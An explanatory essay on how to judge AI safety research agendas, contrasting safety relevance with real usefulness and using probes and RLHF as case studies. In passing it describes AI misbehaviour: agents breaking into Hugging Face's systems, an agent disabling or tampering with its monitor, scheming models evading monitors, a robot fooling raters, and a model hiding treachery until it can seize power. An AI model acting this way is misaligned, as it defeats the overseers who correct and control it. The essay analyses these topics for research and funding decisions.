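# Relevance to safety versus actual usefulness: how to judge an AI safety research agenda

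## AI safety research and the problem of judging it

AI safety research is technical work on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Researchers study how AI systems fail, how to train them to behave as their makers intend, and how to catch them when they misbehave. Some attack finished products with trick questions, and others prove theorems about machines that nobody has built yet. It is hard to decide which of this work deserves years of effort and millions of dollars, because a project can be about a danger without doing anything to reduce it.

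The usual definition of AI safety research leaves open whether the research is useful. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series of surveys, defines "AI safety" as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. A project therefore qualifies if its researchers meant to prevent harm, whether or not they prevented any. This is a sensible rule for a survey, since the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and could hardly have traced the consequences of every paper. But a funder who reads the list learns what researchers are worried about, and much less about which of them are helping.

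### How a language model is made

Much current safety research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers set the weights through an automated process called training, which has two main stages.

In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous quantity of text to predict each next piece from what came before. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal about the world and can continue almost any text,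 but it is an unreliable assistant and may well respond to a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the base model to a use. Developers may train it on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. When the reward is based on people's ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and computer code, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers then add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests. A model is called an "agent" when it has tools, such as a web browser, and code that lets it plan and act over many steps.

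Safety researchers work on every part of this process. Some filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, some use fine-tuning to shape a model's character, and some build monitors that watch an agent while it works.

A system's *capabilities* are what it is able to do, whatever it aims at. Its *alignment* is the degree to which it aims at what its developers or users intend. For example, the ability to find security holes in software is a capability, while whether a model looks for them only when its user asks is a matter of alignment. In principle, any level of capability can occur with any degree of alignment, and many safety researchers worry most about a very capable system with the wrong aims.

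In practice, gains in safety and capability are difficult to separate. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining. Much alignment work also takes place at that stage, and a single round of fine-tuning can make a model both more obedient and more skilled. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short assessment of the field, models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, part of the improvement in alignment might have come with better models anyway, so a rising score is not enough to show that a safety team's work caused it.

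Those scores mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that researchers can compare one model with another. Some benchmarks test graduate-level science or programming, and others test honesty or resistance to manipulation. They make research much easier because a team can try an idea and get a score the same day. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Some tests are out of date or too narrow, and sometimes the test questions have leaked into the training data. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, which makes good behaviour harder to measure.

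A benchmark for safety also needs a *threat model*, which is a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. "AI could be dangerous" is too vague to count. One threat model is that a person with no training in biology uses a chatbot to get past the laboratory steps that would otherwise stop them from making a pathogen. Another is that an agent with access to a company's computers switches off the software that monitors it. The two call for quite different research, because a filter on questions about viruses does nothing to stop the agent.

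### Who does the research, and who has to choose

Companies that build the leading AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety research teams. Governments have set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Universities and nonprofit groups also do safety research, and some researchers work independently on grants.

The size of the field depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The *Shallow review* guessed that more than 500 full-time equivalents on the companies' fine-tuning teams work on what it terms "iterative alignment", meaning the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs towards what its developers want. Their work makes models better behaved, and it also makes them better products. Counting all of them gives a much larger field than counting only people whose main purpose is to reduce risk. The disagreement is partly about definitions,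 but it is also unclear how much of the work on making a model pleasant and obedient reduces the risk of serious harm.

People usually argue about research agendas rather than single papers. A *research agenda* is a connected programme of questions and methods that researchers pursue over years towards a stated goal. The *Shallow review* has more than seventy entries of roughly this kind, and they vary widely. One of the busiest is red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what they can make the models do; the survey lists 57 outputs for it. Much of that work bears on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make it misbehave. Interpretability is the attempt to understand the computations inside a model, and one branch of it, which breaks a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts, has 44 outputs. Researchers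 working on debate, which has six outputs, hope that true claims are, in the end, easier to argue for than false ones, so that a person could learn the truth by watching two AI systems argue. Agent foundations, with ten outputs, is the search for mathematical definitions of notions such as agency that a plan for aligning a very powerful AI might need.

None of these counts measures value. An agenda may have few papers because it is a bad idea, because it is hard, or because hardly anyone has tried it. The survey's compilers also admit that they mostly capture work already clear enough to write a paper about, so early and strange ideas are probably under-represented.

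Researchers have to choose among these agendas for their own work, since learning one well takes years. Newcomers often choose through fellowships, which pair them with an experienced mentor for a few months. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg studies the projects on offer at four such fellowships and describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Company managers make similar bets when they assign staff and computing time.

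Funders judge research agendas by choosing which to pay for, and a few funders matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in about twenty areas, from tests of whether safeguards would hold against an uncooperative model to "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". It also paid for Arb Research's survey and supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant.

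Much larger sums may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. Only some of that money would go to AI safety, but even a small fraction would pay for many grants the size of Redwood's, and someone would have to decide who gets them.

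### Why the benefits are hard to observe

Medicine has a good way of finding out whether an intervention works. In a vaccine trial, researchers randomly give volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then count how many people in each group fall ill. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is strong evidence that the vaccine caused it. If the disease is spreading quickly, researchers can get an answer within months. This method requires that the disease already exists and that researchers can count the harm the vaccine is meant to prevent.

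The harms that most concern AI safety researchers have not yet occurred. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and on weaknesses in computer security robust, but for risks that may come with future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. One such risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. A method that prevents loss of control would therefore produce no change in the record of harms.

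Smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, do happen and are useful evidence of how agents fail. They are weaker evidence of what past research achieved, because a breach does not show how many other breaches safeguards prevented.

The AI systems of greatest concern do not exist yet, so researchers test their methods on current models and hope that the results carry over. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* gives a plausible way this could fail. By its account, models have so far shown little significant scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), so developers can use some models to monitor others. If later models start to scheme, their awareness of their own situation would make alignment hard even to measure. A monitoring method could then have an excellent record until people needed it most.

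The deepest difficulty is that we can't observe what would have happened without the safety work. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose that ten years pass and no novice builds such a weapon with a chatbot's help. The safeguards may have worked, or the practical barriers, such as getting hold of materials and handling them without an accident, may have been enough by themselves. The outcome alone would not show which explanation is right, and Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of those barriers is hard to assess.

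Researchers can train one model with a safety method and one without, then compare how they behave. Much of the field's experimental evidence comes from such comparisons, which show how the method affects a model under test. How much harm the method prevents also depends on whether developers adopt it and whether the behaviour tested is related to the eventual danger. Outsiders often cannot check whether developers have adopted a method, because companies disclose little about how they build and safeguard their most advanced systems.

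Vaccine researchers sometimes face a milder version of this problem. When a disease is too rare for them to count cases in a trial, they may measure antibodies in the blood instead. They can trust this substitute to the extent that earlier trials with case counts showed which antibody levels are associated with protection. AI safety researchers also have many substitute measures, but they have no earlier catastrophes to calibrate them with.

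A strong theory could make up for some of this. Engineers can judge a bridge before anyone drives across it because they understand loads and materials. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), another funder's statement of its research priorities, describes developing the most advanced AI as closer to "alchemy" than to a mature science. If that is right, nobody can yet predict from theory how a safety method will perform in a system ten times as capable.

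Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A funder is in much the same position, because the research most worth having is ready before the harm occurs.

### Two projects with the same motive

In a hypothetical example, two teams of equal size share the second threat model above, in which an agent switches off its monitor. Both teams are sincere and competent, and the opening pages of their grant proposals are interchangeable.

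The first team spends a year building a test that gives an agent ordinary office tasks along with a chance to tamper with its own logs. A developer runs the test before a release and finds tampering in some trials, so it delays the release and moves the monitor to a machine the agent cannot reach. The second team spends the same time running an experiment with a very small model, in an artificial setting where switching off the monitor earns a higher reward. The paper is careful and other researchers cite it often, but no developer does anything differently because of it.

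A survey that sorts projects by their aims would list both under the same heading. After a year, though, only one has changed how anyone builds or releases an AI system, so that team appears to have done more for safety. That judgment could still change. The developer might have moved its monitor anyway, or might now trust a test that a cleverer agent would pass. The small experiment might lead to a much better design years later. A funder with money for only one project would have to weigh these possibilities at the start of the year, with only two proposals describing the same danger to go on.

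## What makes research relevant to safety, and what makes it useful

People use "safety research" to mean at least five things. Some mean research done by someone who wants to prevent harm from AI. Others go by subject matter, so any paper about deceptive AI counts, whoever wrote it. Others go by the label and count whatever a safety team publishes. The term can also mean research whose method has a certain property, such as attention to rare disasters, or research that has made harm less likely.

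A project has *safety relevance* if its motive, subject or label connects it with a way AI could cause serious harm. Its *usefulness* is how much it reduces harm or risk, compared with what would have happened without it. Usefulness can be negative, since research can also make harm more likely. Neither definition includes the properties of the project's method, but these may still be good evidence of usefulness, and a funder who has to decide before the work begins needs some evidence.

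The *Shallow review* defined the field by its researchers' intentions. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a similar definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice they often use a narrower one that focuses mainly on catastrophes from future systems and treats bias and privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition partly because people would then compare all efforts to reduce harm on their merits, so even on their view, a project's aim can make it safety research without showing that it is useful.

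### Relevant work that may have no effect

OpenAI's research on "weak-to-strong generalization" had a clear safety motive. The researchers used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that he thought the work unpromising from the start and criticised it internally. A commenter on his essay recalls that the project was meant to put alignment in terms that mainstream machine-learning researchers could work with, and that this "didn't pan out". Nobody in the exchange doubted the safety motive. These are only two people's opinions of the work, and its experiments could have taught somebody something even if it failed to recruit researchers.

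An important safety topic doesn't guarantee useful research either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for work on agent foundations, published a paper that formalised "convergent instrumental goals". These are aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help an AI pursue almost any other aim, and they are central to many arguments that a powerful AI could be dangerous. Ngo now thinks the paper wasn't very useful, especially compared with MIRI's other research. He sees it as one of several attempts to translate alignment ideas for an audience that mostly did not want them.

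In 2021, the label "alignment project" would have given an outsider a poor idea of what WebGPT, a system that let OpenAI's language models browse the internet, would lead to. In a later essay, *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo remembers his colleague John Schulman arguing that WebGPT could be considered an alignment project, roughly because models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument apparently attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a researcher from that period described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI, though Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

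*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety by association" for one way research gets labelled as safety work. When a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases a paper, readers often assume that it is relevant to safety. Ren and colleagues think some of these papers would pass for ordinary capabilities work if they had a different framing and author list. They write that whether an area counts as safety-relevant is "often sociological rather than scientific". They add that companies have public-relations reasons to present capability gains as safety gains, and that researchers have a similar reason when they apply for grants.

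Their paper's main evidence concerns benchmarks, and they offer this account of labels as an explanation without testing it. It could be tested fairly easily by showing researchers the same papers with and without the authors' names and measuring how often their classification changes. Until someone does this, the size of the effect is a guess. Still, the incentives are real enough that a funder should give the label very little weight.

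### Useful work with no safety motive

Linear probes began as a way to study neural networks, and companies now use their descendants to catch people misusing AI. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. If the resulting score separates, say, pictures with lions from those without, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

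In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to networks that classify images. In one well-known network, a probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong, while a probe near the output got 31% wrong, and the error fell almost steadily from layer to layer. They compared probes to thermometers and recommended them for understanding networks and finding faults in bad ones. They gave no safety motive, although Yoshua Bengio later led the *International AI Safety Report*.

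Ten years later, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed while answering. Their best probes did about as well as a separate language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the findings informed Google's use of probes in the public version of Gemini. In similar work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining a linear probe with a separate classifier makes a defence cheaper to run and harder to break, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

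By November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues had improved the method further in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* by replacing the simple weighted sum with a small network that keeps track of the conversation so far. In their test, the network caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model that read the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. When they replayed a collection of recorded attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

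This is good evidence that probes detect misuse, but weaker evidence about how much harm they prevent. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new monitor, and Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did little to reduce the success of attackers who could adapt. Still, a monitor on a public product can stop some attacks, and most safety papers can't offer that much.

Probing as a whole has been useful, but any one of the early papers may have made little difference. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, attributes what may be the first probing studies to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. They wanted a better way to evaluate those representations. Since several groups had the idea at about the same time, probes would probably exist today without Alain and Bengio's 2016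 paper.

### Ngo's case against sorting research by its effects

Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) argues against sorting research by its effects. Under that scheme, work would be alignment research to the extent that people can use it to make AI systems more aligned, and capabilities research to the extent that they can use it to make them more capable. Ngo argues that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research creates three problems.

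His first premise is that the effects of research are hard to predict. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. A deep discovery about neural networks would likewise have many uses. His examples from AI include RLHF and methods for catching a model's errors, which can also help developers produce better training data. MIRI kept some of its agent foundations research secret because it feared the work could speed up AI. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI gives a reason to expect alignment research to advance capabilities too. To aim an AI system properly, researchers must understand it better, and in doing so they will notice ways to improve it. He guesses that the first big capability gains would come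 before the first big alignment gains.

The history of probes supports the premise, since nobody reading about lion pictures in 2016 could have been expected to foresee that probes would be used to monitor for cyberattacks. But a team that builds a test at a developer's request has a much better idea of who will use it, and for what, than a team looking for general laws of deep learning.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, which is Ngo's second premise. People who think alignment is extremely difficult, such as MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended that work. Two such people could agree on exactly how a method would affect next year's chatbots and still disagree about whether anyone should develop it. Much of this disagreement is about threat models, so better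 evidence about how AI systems fail could narrow it, but has not yet done so.

The third premise is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work. Ngo calls it "applications research", because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to carry over to others. A better system for reading chest X-rays would be an example. Comparing the numbers of "alignment researchers" and "capabilities researchers" is therefore misleading if the second group includes everyone outside alignment. The premise is a weaker objection to sorting research by its effects, since a narrow project could score close to zero on both alignment and capabilities.

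Ngo therefore falls back on general features that make research more likely to help, such as a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects to escape detection. He compares this to computer security, which takes different skills and tends to get neglected unless some team has it as its main priority, even though every programmer would ideally build secure software.

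The other feature is the study of cognition rather than behaviour. Ngo thinks researchers should try to understand neural networks scientifically, but he narrows the focus to cognition because some scientific work, such as research on the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, will mostly help people build better training algorithms. He likens machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner described patterns of reward and response and thought that science could not study mental states. Psychologists later found that they needed to study thought as well. Ngo argues that when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, researchers will find it hard to predict what it does next without knowing what goes on inside it.

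Combining the two criteria gives him a table, with his own examples in each cell:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

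Scaling means training larger models on more data. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and debate is one proposal. Researchers working on AI control assume that a model may be hostile and design safeguards that would work even if it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the step-by-step procedure a network has learned, whereas concept-based interpretability looks for particular concepts in its activations. Ngo defines alignment research as work close to the bottom-right corner of his grid and capabilities research as work close to the top-left, with a spectrum between them. He admits that where he places each topic is subjective. For example, he put adversarial robustness under engineering because the best defences are still rather makeshift, even though researchers have done plenty of rigorous science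 on it.

Ngo's criteria are also predictions about effects, so his first premise still applies to them to some extent. They could still be useful, because a general tendency among research projects might be easier to spot than the outcome of any one project, just as an insurer can predict the accident rate among ten thousand drivers without knowing which of them will crash. But the insurer has records of past accidents, while Ngo relies on analogies with security and psychology, which make his criteria plausible but don't show how often research that meets them turns out to help.

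The table also classifies work by kind, regardless of results, so a failed project in agent foundations is in the same corner as a successful one. Ngo partly conceded this point when a reader suggested that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might even do harm. He agreed that the feasibility of a direction should count too. A method can also change columns when someone finds a new use for it. Probes would probably fall under concept-based interpretability, in the average-case column, yet Google uses them against rare and deliberate misuse.

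A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* liked the general approach, reframed both criteria and added two more:

- *Gears-level or surface-level.* Good research explains the mechanism behind a result. Studying a model's internals is not enough, because a researcher may learn only that performance rises when someone adjusts a certain setting.
- *Robust or fragile.* A fragile method works if its users can fail, repair the system and try again. They need a robust one where even a single failure is unaffordable.
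- *Two-body or one-body.* Alignment involves an AI and the people it should serve, who are often confused about what they want, so research has to cover both.
- *Precise or vague.* Mathematical and preferably quantitative statements are better than informal ones, although a precise law about how performance grows with size may explain nothing about the mechanism.

The reviewer prefers the first option in each pair because surface-level and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable but are unlikely to be enough to align it. This argument is clearer than the analogy with psychology. In ordinary product development, a company can usually fix a failure and release a new version, so it has little need for methods that work the first time.

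### Whether motives should count

One reader of Ngo's essay preferred a simpler definition, that alignment research is work that primarily aims to make AI systems aligned. The best argument for this definition is that researchers usually state their goals, and know them far better than the long-term effects of their work or its position in a three-by-three table. The reader also advised anyone who wakes up every morning wondering how to build a more powerful AI to start wondering instead whether that AI would be aligned, and how to improve the odds.

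Ngo replied that people should judge the research itself. His main example was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Under the reader's definition, someone could study all of Olah's papers and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher, because the answer would depend on how much he cared about alignment and how much he enjoyed finding out how networks work. Ngo thinks such curiosity is one of the best predictors of major breakthroughs. He also warned that if grants and invitations go to people with the right motives, applicants will learn to claim those motives and the field will turn into a faction.

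Much of the disagreement disappeared once the reader explained that grantmakers should assess whether proposed research seems useful, whatever its authors intend. The remaining question, whether people who want to make AI safe choose more useful projects, is empirical. Another participant thought they do, and praised the interpretability researcher Sam Marks for getting results by deliberately aiming at usefulness, while noting that Marks built on the work of people who had not. Someone else considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment and blamed his motives. These are anecdotes, and they support different conclusions. Knowing a researcher's motives may help a funder guess what the researcher will do when a project changes course, but motives are poor evidence about the project.

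Judging research by its effects has a weakness that Ngo later emphasised. In *What just happened?*, he argues that people at the leading AI companies justified nearly anything by its supposed consequences, because the future was so uncertain that anyone could imagine a way their project would help. He now thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has "lost most of its meaning". This is a good reason to be wary of claims of usefulness, but it doesn't support judging by motive instead, since several people who worked on WebGPT were sincerely motivated by alignment. A better response is to make researchers explain how their work would reduce harm, so that someone with less at stake can check.

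### Three hard cases

A company could justify training the world's most powerful model by saying that safety researchers need something realistic to study. By Ngo's account, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument for building GPT-2 and GPT-3, in significant part because stronger models would help alignment research. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares criticizes an extreme version of the argument, in which an imaginary researcher builds ever more capable systems for others to study and promises to stop just before disaster.

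If the managers are sincere, their motive makes the training run relevant to safety. It is useful if its lessons reduce risk by more than the model adds, including any risk from encouraging competitors. Both effects depend on what would have happened without the run. If a rival would have trained a similar model six months later, researchers gain only six months of earlier study, and the public faces the dangers only six months sooner. But if the run makes the rival hurry, the harm could be much larger.

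A negative result can be useful without protecting anyone directly. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with general capabilities. They advised researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve anyway and work on problems that will persist. If fifty researchers take that advice and do better work as a result, the paper deserves some credit for the improvements they wouldn't have made on their own. If the advice is wrong and they abandon something valuable, the paper has done harm. The finding would be worth very little if everyone read it and carried on as before.

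Finally, some work only trains new researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the training programme ML4Good, reports that by participants' own estimates, about half of their subsequent work would not be happening without it. Suppose its graduates complete twenty projects. On that estimate, ten exist because of the programme. If two of those ten reduce risk, the programme's usefulness is the value of those two minus the value of whatever the graduates would have done instead. The estimate may be too high, because people who have just changed careers can easily overestimate how much the programme influenced them, and some may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. A student's practice paper can also be worth writing despite having no research value, if its author does something useful five years later.

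## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: aims and results

RLHF is a good test case for the distinction between relevance and usefulness. The researchers who developed it had a clear safety motive. Companies then built it into their chatbots, so its effects are easier to observe than those of most safety research. Experts on the method still disagree about whether it has made anyone safer.

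### How RLHF works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write a rule for scoring one. A programmer can reward a chess program for winning, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer to a question about grief is. Developers therefore collect people's judgments, train a second network to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward for training the first.

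*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers made a starting model by fine-tuning GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

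The second network, called the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The researchers assume that the gap between two rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, $\theta$, so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In other words, it minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

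$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the contractor prefers A, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the contractor prefers B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and the training algorithm makes a larger correction, which narrows the gap.

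In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

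Here $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT's full objective also has a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Without this term, the model got worse at some other tasks, such as translation.

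A weak penalty (a small $\beta$) turns a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. The objective is then highest when the odds of A over B are $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1. The best trained model gives A 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 88% when it is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when it is 0.1. If A were the worse answer and the contractors preferred it only because it sounded more confident, the model with $\beta$ at 0.1 would still give it almost every time.

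### Why safety researchers built it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and he defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He never expected a basic version to be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage.

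Christiano already had ideas for dealing with these difficulties, but few people were interested in them. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. He hoped that a working system would persuade them to take the deeper problems seriously.

He argues that a field usually makes progress by solving real problems one at a time. A researcher who proposes a cure for a speculative failure of RLHF will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail. Building a basic version of RLHF would also show which other research was unnecessary. He says much of the older work on alignment mattered only if learning from people took an impossible amount of feedback.

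Building RLHF would also expose its failures. Christiano agrees that there are reasonable arguments about how RLHF will eventually go wrong, but he thinks the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously and would learn more by studying a real system.

More ambitious proposals, such as debate and schemes where AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, still need the components of RLHF, because a model has to learn from a person whose judgments are expensive. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then use debate to go beyond it.

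### The backflip and InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reported that the researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and that the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

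On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. These results answered the practical objection well, at least for tasks that people can judge at a glance.

Some failures were also informative. A robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

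Five years later, InstructGPT gave similarly strong results for language. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

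This was a real gain in alignment, since the model did more of what its users intended. Its effect on serious harm was less clear. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it produced more toxic text when asked to. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. An obedient model would give more help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, so RLHF reduces this risk only if developers also use it to train refusals. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method could do this but left it for later work.

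### Five questions about whether RLHF is good

By late 2022, people in AI safety were arguing about whether RLHF was promising, hopeless or just capabilities research, often with different questions in mind. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separated these questions and answered each one. Five of them are especially relevant to judging a research agenda.

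| Question | Shlegeris's answer in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Is RLHF with unaided human raters a promising way to align a very powerful AI? | No, it would probably go badly |
| Is RLHF likely to be a component of a good plan? | Yes, very likely |
| Should researchers study schemes that build on it? | Yes, much of the best alignment research would probably look like this |
| Were the first papers on it worth writing? | Yes, they had some value |
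| Should people now work on improving RLHF itself? | He didn't normally recommend it, though it would probably help alignment |

Shlegeris has two kinds of worry about RLHF as a complete plan. One is *oversight problems*, which occur when people can't judge the AI's actions correctly. Suppose a model proposes changes to a bank's software. If the raters can't tell whether a change is safe, their ratings won't train the model to write safe ones. If they rate a neat but insecure change as good, they will train the model to write more changes that fool them.

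*Catastrophe problems* would remain even if every rating were correct. A model might behave perfectly during training while it waits for an opportunity to seize power. The RLHF objective depends only on the model's outputs, so a trustworthy model and a treacherous one get the same reward if their outputs are the same. Raters could penalise the treacherous model once it acted, but by then it might be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

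Shlegeris compares RLHF with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. Almost any plan for aligning a neural network will use backpropagation, but nobody would call it an alignment technique. Likewise, he expects developers of powerful models to fine-tune them on somebody's evaluations, probably with AI tools that help the evaluators and a team that searches for inputs that make the model misbehave.

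This is also why he is unenthusiastic about improving RLHF. A more efficient version could be valuable if researchers had a good plan that needed careful judgments from a few excellent raters, because they might then need only thousands of judgments instead of millions. But greater efficiency would not solve the oversight or catastrophe problems, and it might bring powerful AI sooner.

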